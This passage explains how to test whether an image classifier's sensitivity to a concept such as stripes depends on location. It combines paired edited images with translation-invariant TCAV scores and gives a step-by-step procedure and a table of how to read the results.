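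The solution is to make two versions of each picture, one with the concept and one with a neutral substitute, and to shift both as a whole. The effect of the concept at location *p* is

*E*(*p*) = output with the concept at *p* − output with the substitute at *p*.

In an invariant network, *E*(*p*) is the same at every position. In the example, it is 10 − 4 = 6 both at the original position and after a shift by two places.

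Elements is well suited to this because a program can change one triangle from solid to striped without changing anything else. Suppose this change raises the raw output for "striped triangles" from 6.5 to 8.0 when the triangle is on the left, and from 6.9 to 7.2 when it is on the right. *E* is then 1.5 on the left and 0.3 on the right, so stripes affect the output much more on the left. Generating an Elements image takes 0.004 seconds, so a tester can make thousands of such pairs quickly. In photographs, the tester has to edit the texture of an object or insert something, as Rane and colleagues did with the microscope lens.

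A combined test could run as follows:

1. Choose the class, the concept, the locations, the layers and the largest difference that would not matter.
2. Calculate *E* at each location for many pictures. Include shifts that are not multiples of the network's total stride.
3. Use translation-invariant CAVs to check whether the concept matters to the class at all.
4. Build matching probe datasets for the locations, and repeat the test with a second collection of concept images.
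5. Check the CAVs with contribution maps, changed backgrounds, uncovered photographs and comparisons with related concepts.
6. Balance the class images over locations. Compute the TCAV scores and the average *S* for at least 30 CAVs per location in every chosen layer.
7. Report a confidence interval for each difference, next to the differences between the pretend groups.

The moving experiment and the CAV test have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than repeating either one. The moving experiment measures the output directly, but editing the pictures may itself affect the network's response. The CAV test does not require editing objects in the class images, but it relies on a vector that may not represent the intended concept.

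| *E* differs between locations | CAV results differ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network is not invariant for this concept and class |
| Yes | No | The network is not invariant for the edited pictures, and the CAV test probably missed it |
| No | Yes | Dependence on location is not established |
| No | No | Invariance is supported at the tested locations, if the intervals lie within the chosen limit |

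If only *E* differs, the moving experiment should take precedence because it measures invariance directly. The CAV test can miss the effect if the two sides differ in strength but not in sign, or if a ReLU responds to a full set of stripes but not to a tiny step towards them. The result may not extend to unedited photographs, which the tester can check using pictures that naturally show the concept on one side or the other.

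If only the CAV results differ, the most likely causes are unbalanced class images and entangled concepts. But the moving experiment counts against the CAV test only if it can detect an effect. If *E* is close to zero at every location, the network may not have recognised the edited stripes as stripes, and the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of their location. If *E* is clearly positive and equal everywhere, the tester should not conclude from the CAV scores that the network is location-dependent.

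The network can also depend on location for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, the outputs with and without stripes may both fall by 2 on the right-hand side of the image, which leaves *E* unchanged. The network is then not invariant for the class, but the stripes are not the reason. The same procedure can next test the object's shape or its background.
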